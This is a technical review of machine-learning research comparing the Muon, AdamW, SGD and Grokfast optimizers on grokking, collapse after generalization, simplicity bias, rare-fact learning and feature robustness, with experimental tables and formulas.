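Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon and AdamW on a transformer. The tasks included addition, multiplication, division and exponentiation modulo 97, greatest common divisors, and the parity of ten-bit numbers. They ran each task with standard softmax, StableMax and sparsemax. Across all tasks and softmax variants, held-out accuracy first reached 95% after an average of 102.89 epochs with Muon and 153.09 with AdamW.

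The difference is far larger than chance would explain, but the pooled average does not show which tasks Muon helped on. The paper gives no learning rates, so a better-tuned AdamW might close part of the gap. It lists five possible reasons for the speedup, such as wider exploration and more stable training, but does not test them separately.

Janati and colleagues varied the settings of both Muon and AdamW. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, checked it every 100 steps, and counted it as having grokked at the first of five consecutive checks with at least 95% held-out accuracy. Over five random seeds, the median time to grok was 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW. But they had chosen that AdamW setting for stability, and the fastest one took 6,300 steps.

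All nine Muon settings grokked within 100,000 steps, compared with seven of eleven AdamW settings. Weak weight decay may explain most of the AdamW failures, because three of the four failed settings removed at most 0.03% of each weight per step. Muon's advantage is modest when decay is matched. At a decay of 0.3% per step, two Muon settings grokked in 5,400 and 8,500 steps, and two AdamW settings grokked in 8,200 and 8,500.

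The gap was wider on harder versions of the task. When trained on only 20% of the sums, the network grokked after 15,100 steps with Muon but not within 100,000 with AdamW. A four-layer network grokked after 52,600 steps with Muon but not within 300,000 with AdamW. Each comparison used one pair of runs, with AdamW settings chosen for the original task.

Muon's advantage is also smaller in time than in steps. In the deeper networks, a Muon step took about 1.8 times as long as an AdamW step. A two-layer network needed 2,300 steps (133 seconds) with Muon and 5,100 steps (170 seconds) with AdamW.

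*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) adds information about the curvature of the loss to Muon's update, which may make it grok sooner. On addition modulo 103, this version grokked after 290 updates, compared with 2,320 for ordinary Muon. On addition modulo 107, it took 220 updates, compared with 4,520. Each comparison used only one seed.

### Which part of Muon causes the speedup?

Wang tested orthogonalization and the scale factor γ separately. γ is the square root of the ratio of a matrix's outputs to its inputs, with a minimum of 1. It doubles the step for a matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs and leaves a square matrix's step unchanged.

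The experiment used a one-layer transformer, 40% of the sums modulo 97 and a learning rate of 0.001. Wang recorded two times for each run. The first-crossing time is the step at which held-out accuracy first reaches 95%, and the stable time is the step from which it stays there until training ends. The figures are means over five seeds:

| Update for the hidden matrices | First-crossing time | Stable time |
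|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Scale factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 |

Removing the scale factor made no clear difference. Without orthogonalization, the network took longer on average than with AdamW, and its times varied widely. Wang concludes that orthogonalization causes the speedup.

However, removing orthogonalization also makes the step proportional to the gradient, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the hidden matrices may barely move. Janati and colleagues also removed it, but raised the learning rate to 0.3. Their network then grokked after 3,100 steps, sooner than with any of their nine Muon settings. This happened in three runs, but they differed only in hardware and numerical precision, and the loss later became non-finite in all three. The result still suggests that some of the difference in Wang's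 experiment comes from step size rather than from evening out the patterns.

Muon was faster than AdamW on multiplication, with a first-crossing time of 1,850 steps compared with 2,250, but slower on subtraction. On subtraction, full Muon took 8,925 steps and one of its five runs never reached 95%, while AdamW took 5,850 and succeeded in every run. Wang attributes the subtraction result to the scale factor and writes that the versions without it beat both full Muon and AdamW. But by the paper's reported times, orthogonalization alone was slower than AdamW, at 6,230 steps, and only a version with a single Newton–Schulz iteration was faster, at 5,040.

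Wang also found that the largest singular value at the first crossing was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. This direction is expected, because Muon limits the largest singular value of each update. Wang calls Muon's solution lower-norm, but a matrix with a small largest singular value can still have a large weight norm if many of its other singular values are nearly as large. The networks also differ in the frequencies they use, which a later section examines.

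### When the fastest optimizer is not the most stable

Muon variants can rank differently depending on whether we measure the time to first reach 95% accuracy or the stable time. In a comparison with eight seeds, a version with one Newton–Schulz iteration and no scale factor first reached 95% after 1,395 steps, against 1,750 for full Muon. But its accuracy later collapsed in six of the eight runs, in some cases to 23%. Its stable time was 3,800 steps, while full Muon's was still 1,750.

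Wang tentatively suggests that incomplete orthogonalization lets the weights drift away from the solution under weight decay. The problem disappeared at a lower learning rate of 0.0003, where the one-iteration version was the first to reach 95% and remained stable afterward.

The ranking of AdamW and Muon can also change. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW crossed the threshold slightly earlier, after 838 steps compared with Muon's 881, but Muon had the shorter stable time, at 6,631 steps compared with 7,769.

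Stable time also depends on when the experimenter stops training, because a longer run gives accuracy more chances to fall. In Wang's sweep over learning rates, Muon's stable time at a learning rate of 0.001 was 4,744 steps, compared with 1,856 in the main experiment at the same setting. Longer runs in the sweep are a likely reason for the difference.

### Collapse after grokking

Janati and colleagues continued training for up to 100,000 steps, and held-out accuracy later fell below 95% with all nine Muon settings. The lowest accuracy for each Muon setting ranged from 90% down to 0.78%, which is about the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell below 95% with four of the seven AdamW settings that had grokked, and those four all used learning rates of 0.003 or more.

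In the five-seed comparison, accuracy was below 95% at 137 to 321 of the roughly 950 later checks with Muon, and at no more than two with AdamW. Accuracy rarely collapsed with AdamW, but in one case it fell to 28%.

In the collapses that Janati and colleagues examined closely, accuracy on the training questions fell along with held-out accuracy. The networks were therefore not going back to a lookup table, which would have kept the training answers. In one run, held-out accuracy dropped from 100% to 19% within ten steps but recovered quickly, reaching 99.9% within 300 steps.

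To find the damaged part, Janati and colleagues saved five networks immediately before and after the update that caused the collapse. They then combined the features from one moment with the readout from the other:

| Run | Before the update | New features, old readout | Old features, new readout | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
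| 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 91.3% | 98.7% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

The new features worked at least as well as the old ones when paired with the old readout, but the new readout failed with either set of features. AdamW trained the readout in these networks, so the immediate cause of the failure was AdamW's update, not Muon's.

The collapsed networks' features also still held the information needed to answer the held-out questions. Janati and colleagues trained a new readout on each collapsed network's features, using only the training questions, and it answered 98.2 to 100% of the held-out questions correctly. The same procedure reached at most 1.1% on networks at the start of training or while they were memorizing, so the new readout was recovering something the network had learned on the way to generalizing.

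### How rounding damages the readout

The features of different questions had a very large part in common. Just before the collapse, the average feature vector had a length of more than 10,000. If h is the feature vector of a question, μ is the average and ΔW is the change in the readout, then the change in the logits is

ΔW h = ΔW (h − μ) + ΔW μ

The second term is the same for every question. With an average vector of length 10,000, a change of 0.001 in the readout along its direction shifts an answer's logit by 10. Adding only this term to the old logits reproduced each collapse to within 0.33 percentage points, while adding only the first term left held-out accuracy at 87% or more.

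The growth of the average is linked to the rounding error in cross-entropy that Liu, Cao and colleagues found to cause the slingshot effect. The gradients for all the possible answers should add up to zero, but the error stops them from doing so. Plain gradient descent would turn the excess into the same shift for every answer, which does not affect their ranking, but Adam's rescaling makes the shifts differ between answers.

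Janati and colleagues tested this by restarting the five runs from step 6,000, after grokking, with a formula for cross-entropy that avoids the rounding. No run collapsed by step 100,000, and the lowest measured held-out accuracy was 98.9%. All five collapsed with the original formula. All five also collapsed when the researchers instead cut Muon's learning rate to a tenth, although this weakened weight decay in the hidden matrices by the same factor.

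In a shorter test, forcing the gradients to sum to zero prevented collapse, even though they remained inaccurate in other ways. Correcting the gradient only at the step that caused the collapse did not help, because the features were already large and Adam's running averages carried over from earlier steps. A step one hundredth the size would still have lowered the training loss, but the full step was much too large.

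Muon's part in the collapse is less clear. In one run, the size of Muon's updates hardly changed even when the training loss fell to 0.00000015, as expected, since it doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Freezing either the hidden matrices or the readout shortly before a collapse prevented it for the 2,000 steps of the test. The hidden matrices produce the features, so they contribute to the failure even though the last damaging change is in the readout.

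Another repair leaves the loss unchanged. Janati and colleagues froze the embeddings and the readout about 2,000 steps after grokking and let Muon keep training the hidden matrices. In five one-layer runs, accuracy was at least 95% at all 4,519 later checks. In a four-layer network, freezing the embeddings and readout raised mean accuracy over the rest of training from 48% to 97.5%, though some drops remained. This repair requires held-out data to determine when the network has generalized.

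### Networks with normalization

The networks above had no normalization, which rescales the internal vectors to a standard size and is common in language models. Janati and colleagues added it to the one-layer transformer and used the corrected cross-entropy from the start. All four new runs grokked and then collapsed between steps 14,271 and 15,789. An earlier trial run had also grokked and then collapsed.

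This time the damage came from the embeddings. Held-out accuracy was at least 98.4% when the networks kept their old embeddings and everything else was updated, but every network failed when only the embeddings were updated. A newly trained readout recovered 94% of the held-out answers in one run but only 2.7% in another, so in some networks a simple readout could no longer get the answers from the features. The gradients of the loss were accurate to about one part in ten million, which rules out the rounding error in cross-entropy as the cause. Janati and colleagues do not know what caused the harmful change in the embeddings.

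In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) found the damage in yet another location, the hidden layers, in two-layer transformers with normalization trained entirely with AdamW. These networks started with parts copied from a network that had already learned addition, and then learned 2a + b modulo 113. After they had generalized, their accuracy fell from 98% to 19% on average. Restoring the earlier hidden layers brought it back to 66%, while restoring the earlier embeddings and readout left it at 12%. A new readout trained on the damaged features reached 50%, so protecting only the readout would not have been enough.

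### Smaller steps when progress stalls

Jia's remedy, Plateau-Gated Leaky Consolidation, does not depend on knowing which part will fail. It starts once accuracy on a validation set, which is separate from both the training data and the final test, has passed a threshold at two consecutive checks. From then on, the learning rate is

α = α₀ (1 − A) a

where α₀ is the original learning rate, A is the validation accuracy and a is a measure of recent progress between 0 and 1. Every 50 steps, the method computes d, the fraction by which the validation loss has improved on its previous best, and sets

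aₙ = 0.779 aₙ₋₁ + 22.1 d

with any result above 1 cut to 1. An improvement of 1% per check keeps a at 1. If the loss stops improving, a shrinks by 22% at every check, to about 8% of its value after 500 steps. For a network at 90% accuracy, the learning rate would by then be less than 1% of the original.

The method also limits how fast Adam's running average of squared gradients can fall, and stops it from falling at all when a reaches zero. This guards against oversized steps like those that cause the slingshot effect.

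Jia tested the method on tasks with rearrangements of five objects, using 58 two-layer networks that had reached an average accuracy of 73%. Training then continued for 3,000 steps:

| How training continued | Largest drop in accuracy (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdamW | 20.5 | 84.7% |
| Very low learning rate | 0.02 | 79.9% |
| Schedule without feedback, same total learning rate | 2.8 | 87.1% |
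| Jia's method | 0.2 | 84.9% |

The method nearly eliminated the drops and still let the networks improve by 12 percentage points. But the schedule without feedback ended 2 points higher, so the extra protection reduced learning somewhat. On modular arithmetic, where the networks had almost finished learning, the average drop with Jia's method was only 0.03 points.

Jia tested the method only with AdamW. The learning-rate adjustment could also apply to Muon, but Muon keeps no running average of squared gradients, so the second safeguard would protect only the embeddings and the readout.

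## Does learning all patterns at once cost a network shared structure?

Orthogonalization makes the weak patterns in an update as large as the strong ones, which may be why Muon usually generalizes sooner on modular addition. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) argues that this may also cause a network to miss structure that parts of its training data have in common. Gradient descent learns strong patterns first and weaker ones later, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Muon learns them together, so the network may fit each part of the data separately.

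### One pattern after another, or all at once

The theory concerns a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input x by a matrix U and the result by a matrix V. The relationship between inputs and correct answers splits into separate patterns, each with a strength s. The network starts with tiny weights, and σ measures how much of a pattern it has learned so far. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

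dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, which are tiny at first. A pattern therefore grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off at s. This takes time proportional to 1/s, up to a logarithmic factor. While the next pattern is still tiny, the loss hardly changes because the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero even though the loss could still fall.

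Idealized Muon orthogonalizes the current gradient exactly and uses no momentum. Because it discards the size of the gradient, each layer's part of a pattern grows at a constant rate, and the product of the two parts is

σ = t², until σ reaches s

All patterns grow at the same speed, and each is complete at time √s, so the weakest finish first. The table shows two patterns, of strengths 4 and 1, with σ = 0.001 at the start of gradient descent:

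| Time | Gradient descent, strong pattern | Gradient descent, weak pattern | Idealized Muon, strong pattern | Idealized Muon, weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Time is scaled differently under the two rules, so only the order of learning is comparable. At time 1.5, gradient descent has learned 98% of the strong pattern and 2% of the weak one, and the network computes roughly the best function that a single pattern allows. Idealized Muon skips this simpler solution. At time 1, it has fully learned the weak pattern but only a quarter of the strong one.

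These formulas assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that already line up with the patterns. Dragutinović and colleagues credit the Muon result to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues and add a similar one for a simplified form of attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions. Attention has several heads that work in parallel, which gradient descent trains one at a time and idealized Muon trains all at once.

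### Seven input domains and seven output domains

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the order of learning matters for generalization, using a task in which a network can either learn one mapping or memorize many. The network must map each of the numbers 1 to 4 to a particular output vector. It can receive a number through any of seven input domains, each with its own code for the numbers, and give the answer through any of seven output domains. One could think of the domains as text, images and sound. Each domain has its own layer, but all signals pass through the same hidden layer, a 64 × 64 matrix.

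Training used 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output domains. Each input domain appeared only with the output domain of the same number and the next one, so input domain 1 appeared only with output domains 1 and 2. A network that translates every input code into a common internal code can also handle the other 35 pairings, because the mapping is the same for all of them.

The networks trained with SGD and idealized Muon both fit the training data perfectly. The SGD network also gave the correct outputs for the untrained pairings, and its hidden layer used about four directions, as many as the task needs. The idealized Muon network memorized the 14 trained pairings separately. It did poorly on the untrained pairings, and its hidden layer used many more directions.

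The proposed reason is that a common internal code receives a gradient from every trained pairing. Under gradient descent, it therefore grows faster than codes that serve only one pairing, just as the shared weight grows faster than the others in the 101-weight example. Orthogonalization removes this difference in growth rate.

Some of the extra directions in the hidden layer may also have been amplified noise. Dragutinović and colleagues found that once the linear network had almost learned a pattern, the idealized rule amplified the remaining noise into full-sized steps, and the weights kept oscillating. The same may have happened in the routing experiment, which used small random batches that are noisy.

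### Counting in cycles

The next experiment used the full Muon optimizer and a transformer with two layers of two attention heads each. The training sequences count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size, called the skip. With a skip of 3, a sequence might begin 1, 4, 7, 2. The transformer must predict each next number. One rule covers every skip: double the latest number, subtract the one before it, and reduce the result modulo 8. For example, 7 and 5 are followed by 2 × 5 − 7 = 3.

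Dragutinović and colleagues trained transformers with SGD and Muon on the skips 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested them on −2. The SGD transformer predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as skip 2, while the Muon transformer did poorly on it. The SGD transformer relied more on one head than the other, whereas the Muon transformer used both more equally. The result was the same with three or four heads per layer, and when −1 was the unseen skip.

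However, SGD lost its advantage when the researchers made the transformer more like those in common use. The original transformer had a squared-error loss and no normalization or feed-forward layers. Neither optimizer generalized to the unseen skip after any one of three changes: switching to cross-entropy, adding normalization, or adding feed-forward layers. SGD also struggled when each head had a rank of 8 or 4 instead of 12. So learning one head at a time is not enough to find the rule in most transformers. Adam and AdamW failed in the original setup too, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer them to Muon.

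Introducing the skips gradually did not help Muon, although a related method that switches on the weights gradually did help AdamW. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 did not help Muon either, but this was a weak test. The learning rate was 0.0003, so if the code multiplied the decay by the learning rate, as is usual, the stronger setting removed 0.006% of each weight per step. Decay was 50 times as strong in two of the Muon runs by Janati and colleagues that grokked modular addition.

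### A digit and a misleading pixel

Learning patterns in order of strength helps only if the strong patterns are the useful ones. Dragutinović and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits from MNIST. They added one bright pixel to each training image, in a position that depended on the digit. A small image classifier could then learn the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both. They tested the classifier on images without the pixel, and on images with the pixel in the position assigned to a different digit.

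At the standard pixel brightness, the SGD network relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer than the network trained with full Muon, and it reached a higher best accuracy on images without the pixel. When the shape and pixel conflicted, the final SGD network followed the shape more often, while the final Muon network followed the pixel. A simple classifier trained on either network's last hidden layer could identify either the digit or the pixel position perfectly, so both networks had learned both features but differed in how much they relied on each.

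When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD. They argue that a bright pixel becomes the stronger pattern, so SGD learns it first, while Muon still learns the digit's shape alongside it. Earlier studies had concluded that simplicity bias makes SGD more vulnerable than Adam or Muon to misleading features. This experiment shows that the ranking depends on how strong the misleading feature is.

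The comparison uses the best accuracy during training. To stop at that point in practice, one would need test images without the misleading feature.

### Rare facts

Some facts share no structure. A person's birthday doesn't follow from other people's, so a network has to store each one, and equal learning speeds help it learn those that rarely appear in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a language model with 160 million weights on questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and full Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the frequent people. On the rare ones, Muon learned faster than Adam and was substantially more accurate, while SGD did worst.

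A calculation from their theory shows why frequency matters. Suppose there are 1,000 facts, and 200 of them make up 80% of the training data. Each frequent fact then occurs 16 times as often as each rare one. If gradient descent takes one large step from zero weights, the correct answer's score exceeds the others by an amount proportional to the fact's frequency. When the step is large enough to give the correct answers for frequent facts a probability of 99%, this margin is only a sixteenth as large for rare facts, and their correct answers get a probability of 0.2%, barely above chance. With idealized Muon, the rare facts also reach almost 99%. Sign descent, the stand-in for Adam, can do as well as Muon or much worse, depending on which vectors represent the facts.

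Wang, Zhang and colleagues also measured which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon. On ordinary web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that determine what information moves between positions gave 3.59, which is 94% of the improvement. Using it only for the attention matrices that determine which positions information moves between gave 3.89. Earlier research identified the parts that benefit most as the main stores of facts.

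Learning patterns at equal speeds can help even when every fact is equally common. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified attention model learning facts such as "the capital of France is Paris", where the answer depends on a subject (France) and a relation (capital). If there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation, and gradient descent learns the subjects later. For a while, the model names a capital but not the right one. With S subjects and R relations, gradient descent takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subjects as the relations, apart from logarithmic factors. In simulations with 64 subjects and 16 relations, this ratio was about 2 for gradient descent and close to 1 for idealized Muon.

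Idealized Muon also avoids much of the slowdown near the end of training. Gradient descent needs nearly ten times as long to cut the remaining error to a tenth, because its steps shrink as the model becomes confident. Idealized Muon needs only slightly longer. These results concern recall of facts seen in training, not unseen combinations.

### Robust and transferable features

The evidence in Muon's favor is not limited to memory. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained two image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs with full Muon, Adam and SGD, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. They tested the networks on photographs with noise, blur and other damage. They also froze the trained features and fitted a simple classifier to them for new tasks, such as recognizing flowers or car models. The figures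 are mean accuracies over three runs:

| Network and test | Muon | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, damaged photographs | 55.8% | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| Vision transformer, flowers | 86.0% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Vision transformer, car models | 46.4% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-18, damaged photographs | 32.2% | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| ResNet-18, flowers | 85.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18, car models | 53.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |

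Muon did best in every row, although its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 was small. The researchers gave every optimizer the same amount of training but did not match the networks' accuracy on undamaged photographs, so some of the robustness may come from better training overall.

Language models showed the same pattern. On text with typing errors, GPT-2's mean perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 37.9 with Muon and 39.7 with Adam. After further training on the Alpaca instruction dataset, the model first trained with Muon had a mean perplexity of 15.1, and the one first trained with Adam had 16.3. The runs varied by more than half a point, so this second difference is less certain.

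Muon's features were also more varied. In the vision transformer, they used 6.9 effective directions on average, compared with 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. A simplified model suggests how this could happen. Suppose a classifier must distinguish groups, such as dogs and birds, and 100 classes within each group, and that group and class features are equally strong. With idealized Muon, the part of the output that separates groups is 10 times as strong as the part that separates classes within a group. With sign descent, it is 101 times as strong, so the finer distinctions contribute much less. Ruan and colleagues prove that idealized Muon also gives the correct class a larger average lead at the same training loss.

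A larger study found that Muon's advantage in transfer can reverse. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 30 to 600 million weights on different amounts of text, then trained them further on four other datasets. They measured how well each model learned the new material and how much of its original ability it lost. In the main comparison, Muon always had the lower loss before the further training. It also gave the better combination of learning and forgetting when the model was first trained on little text, but AdamW was better when there was enough text. On a set of mathematical questions, AdamW moved ahead at 320 tokens (pieces of text) per weight for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest.

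Ruan and colleagues measured how well their models learned the new material but not what the models forgot, so the two studies may not contradict each other. Li, Gai and colleagues trace the reversal to how far the correct answer's logit is above the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong ones. Muon had the higher ratio after little training text, but AdamW did after a lot.

They found a similar trend in a simple memory with more facts than dimensions, where the stored facts must overlap. As the number of facts per dimension grows, gradient descent improves relative to idealized Muon on this ratio. The theory of Wang, Zhang and colleagues assumes facts that do not overlap, so its guarantee of balanced learning may not hold for such a memory.

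### Do the two sides conflict?

Most of the disagreement arises because different solutions do well on different tests. For invented biographies, a lookup table is the right solution, and a network does better if it also stores the rare entries. For damaged photographs, several useful features help, because a blur that hides one may leave another visible. In the routing and cycle experiments, a network does better if it handles many cases with the same few directions. Li, Di and colleagues make much the same point in calling their results consistent with those of Dragutinović and colleagues.

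The two sides also compare Muon with different optimizers. Its clearest advantages are over Adam, while the experiments on shared structure show it doing worse than SGD. Adam also did worse than SGD in the main digit-and-pixel test, and both Adam and Muon failed the cycle test. In a simplified linear network, sign descent learns all patterns at the same speed, as idealized Muon does. These results therefore provide little evidence that switching from AdamW to Muon makes a network worse at finding shared structure. Switching from Muon to SGD is rarely an option for large language models, because SGD trains them poorly.

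The theorems and the routing experiment use idealized Muon, while the other experiments with trained networks use the full optimizer. This difference can change the solution. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that, in linear classification, Muon with a fixed number of Newton–Schulz iterations and a small stabilizing constant ends at the largest margin for a given Euclidean weight norm, as gradient descent does, rather than at the solution that exact orthogonalization favors. This is probably because the constant dominates once the gradient is tiny, much as ε does in Adam. But the result describes the end of very long training, whereas the loss of simplicity bias occurs early, when gradients are large.

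Modular addition is the best evidence that Muon can find a shared structure. All nine Muon settings that Janati and colleagues tried learned to answer unseen sums after training on 30% of the addition table, about the same fraction as the 14 of 49 pairings in the routing task. Those runs used weight decay, which the idealized rule lacks and which can remove a memorized lookup table late in training. So a network might not need to learn patterns one at a time to reach a shared solution. Running the routing task with full Muon and the same strength of weight decay would test this.

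## Does amplifying slow gradients favor the algorithm or only bring it forward?

Muon changes the balance between the patterns within a single update. Gradient filtering works across many updates, amplifying the part of the gradient that stays the same for many steps relative to the part that fluctuates. The best-known filter, Grokfast, made a small transformer grok up to 50 times sooner in its first tests. Much of that speedup probably came from weight decay, and there is little evidence that the filter makes a network more likely to learn the algorithm than a lookup table.

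### How Grokfast works

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Grokfast* that the fast-changing part of the gradient leads to memorization and the slow part to generalization. They treat each weight's gradient as a signal over time. Grokfast extracts the slow part with a moving average, multiplies it by a gain K and adds it back to the gradient before the optimizer computes its step.

The first version averages the last w gradients:

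ĝₜ = gₜ + K × (mean of the last w gradients)

The best setting in their search was w = 100 and K = 5. Storing 100 past gradients made each step 2.4 times as slow, so they also designed a version with a running average, which stores only one extra number per weight:

μₜ = ρ μₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) gₜ

ĝₜ = gₜ + K μₜ

Suppose ρ = 0.98 and K = 2. If the gradient is constant, μ settles at the same value and the filter triples the gradient. If the gradient flips its sign at every step, μ settles at (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or about 1%, of its size, and the filter enlarges it by only 2%. Slower waves fall in between:

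| How the gradient varies | Factor by which the filter enlarges it |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.00 |
| One wave every 1,000 steps | 2.88 |
| One wave every 100 steps | 1.34 |
| One wave every 10 steps | 1.02 |
| Sign flips at every step | 1.02 |

### The first results

Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with Adam:

| Training method | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy |
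|---|---|
| Adam alone | 39,890 |
| Window filter from the start | 2,940 |
| Window filter from step 500, after the data are fitted | 1,920 |
| Slow part alone from step 500 | Not reached |
| Window filter with weight decay of 0.01 | 790 |
| Running-average filter with weight decay of 0.005 | 910 |

The filter worked better when it started after the network had fitted its training data. This suggests that the filter speeds up the later switch from the lookup table to the algorithm, rather than steering the network away from the table at the start.

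Training with only the slow part of the gradient failed, and Lee and colleagues conclude that grokking quickly requires both parts. But Adam's rescaling cancels any constant gain, so this run amounted to Adam with a long average of old gradients and no extra weight on the current one. Its failure shows that outdated gradients work poorly on their own, not that the fast part contributes to generalization.

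The 50-fold speedup is for a run with both the filter and weight decay, compared with a run with neither. Lee and colleagues also tried the same decay without the filter and describe the training as unstable.

Further tests used tasks on which large starting weights delay generalization. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the network trained with filtered gradients generalized 22 times sooner, though its final accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 91.2%. On film reviews, the best accuracy rose from 84% to 90%. On 100 molecules, the lowest held-out error fell by about half.

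The filter can hardly explain the speedup on digits, because its gain there was only 0.1, which enlarges a steady gradient by at most 10%. The filtered run also had a weight decay of 2, which removes 0.2% of each weight per step. Lee and colleagues describe the remaining settings as defaults, and AdamW's default decay removes only 0.001% per step. If the comparison run used that default, the difference in decay is a far more likely cause of the speedup than the filter.

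### What the filter does over many steps

In plain gradient descent, each gradient moves the weights once. Adding the running-average filter makes it move them again, in small portions over the following steps. For ρ = 0.98 and K = 2, these portions add up to twice the original move, so every gradient eventually has three times its usual effect, whether it was part of a steady trend or a passing fluctuation.

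Over a long stretch, the filter thus multiplies every weight's summed gradient by the same factor. In the 101-weight example, this changes the speed of both optimizers but not their solutions. Gradient descent still ends at s = 100/101 because the filter preserves the ratio between the gradients. Sign descent still ends at ½ because the filter gives all the weights the same sign.

The result could differ in a real network, where the gradient changes as the weights move. The added portions arrive 49 steps late on average, and by then they may no longer point in a useful direction. But this delay doesn't obviously favor an algorithm over a lookup table.

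Tripling the learning rate would have the same long-run effect as the filter, but it would make training less stable. In a valley of curvature h, the stability limit on αh is 2 without either change, where α is the original learning rate. Tripling the rate would lower that limit to 0.67, while the filter lowers it only to 1.96. The filter therefore speeds up movement along gentle slopes with almost no loss of stability on steep ones.

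Ordinary momentum has the same advantage. With β = 2/3, it also triples the effect of each gradient and raises the limit on αh to 3.33. Lee and colleagues stress that their filter adds the average to the gradient before the optimizer acts, whereas momentum is part of the optimizer. But their proof for linear optimizers implies that this order makes no difference for plain gradient descent. In that case, the filter is a kind of momentum with a long memory and extra weight on the newest gradient.

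### How Adam changes the effect

Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its filtered gradient, so the filter no longer speeds up all weights equally. If a weight's gradient is steady, the filter triples both the gradient and the divisor, and the step stays the same. If the gradient combines a small steady part with much larger random noise, the filter triples the steady part but enlarges the noise, and therefore the divisor, by only about 6%, so the weight drifts 2.8 times as fast.

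With Adam, the filter therefore helps weights with noisy gradients, which may not be the weights that serve the algorithm. Suppose the 101-weight model trains on one example per step. The shared weight receives a similar gradient at every step, while each separate weight receives one only once in 100 steps, when its own example comes up. If Adam's average of squared gradients covers many passes through the data, the shared weight at first moves 10 times as fast as each separate weight without the filter, but only 3.6 times as fast with it. The filter therefore favors the table in this example. If these speeds held until the model fitted the data, its answer on an unseen example would be about 0.78 with the filter, compared with 0.91 without it.

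In a larger network, the algorithm might produce the faint, steady gradient while the memorized examples produce the noise around it. The filter would then help the algorithm. Lee and colleagues did not measure which weights or circuits the slow part of the gradient strengthened.

Rounding errors may also have affected their baseline, which used Adam and cross-entropy without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues found that softmax collapse usually prevents grokking in this setup. The filter might reduce that problem by continuing to apply older gradients when the current ones round to zero. Repeating the comparison with a corrected softmax would test this.

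Lee and colleagues found that the filter led to different final weights. Over five runs, the filtered networks ended about a sixteenth as far from their starting weights as the ordinary ones. However, the ordinary networks trained for 300,000 steps without weight decay, which gave them more time and freedom to move farther. Distance also does not show whether the two groups of networks compute their answers differently.

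### Comparisons with equal weight decay

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob reran Grokfast with its official code and published settings. On modular multiplication, the steps to 95% held-out accuracy fell from 55,780 to 910, and on handwritten digits, the steps to 85% fell from 43,100 to 1,800. The original results are therefore reproducible. But because the settings were the same, this replication does not separate the filter from weight decay. (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob call their own egalitarian gradient descent a simplified Grokfast, although it evens out patterns within one gradient and uses no history.)

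Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, gave all methods the same weight decay of 0.001. They trained small transformers on half of all questions in each task and recorded the first step with 95% held-out accuracy. The last column shows their own method, which learns how to change the gradient:

| Task | No filter | Grokfast, window | Grokfast, running average | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
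| a + b mod 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| a − b mod 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| a × b mod 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b mod 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| ac + bd − e mod 7 | Not reached | 8,853 | Not reached | 1,896 |

Grokfast now made almost no difference on multiplication, the task on which Lee and colleagues reported the 50-fold speedup. The network without a filter needed only 1,280 steps, compared with 39,890 for their baseline. Grokfast helped more on subtraction and a² − b, where it sped up learning by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2.

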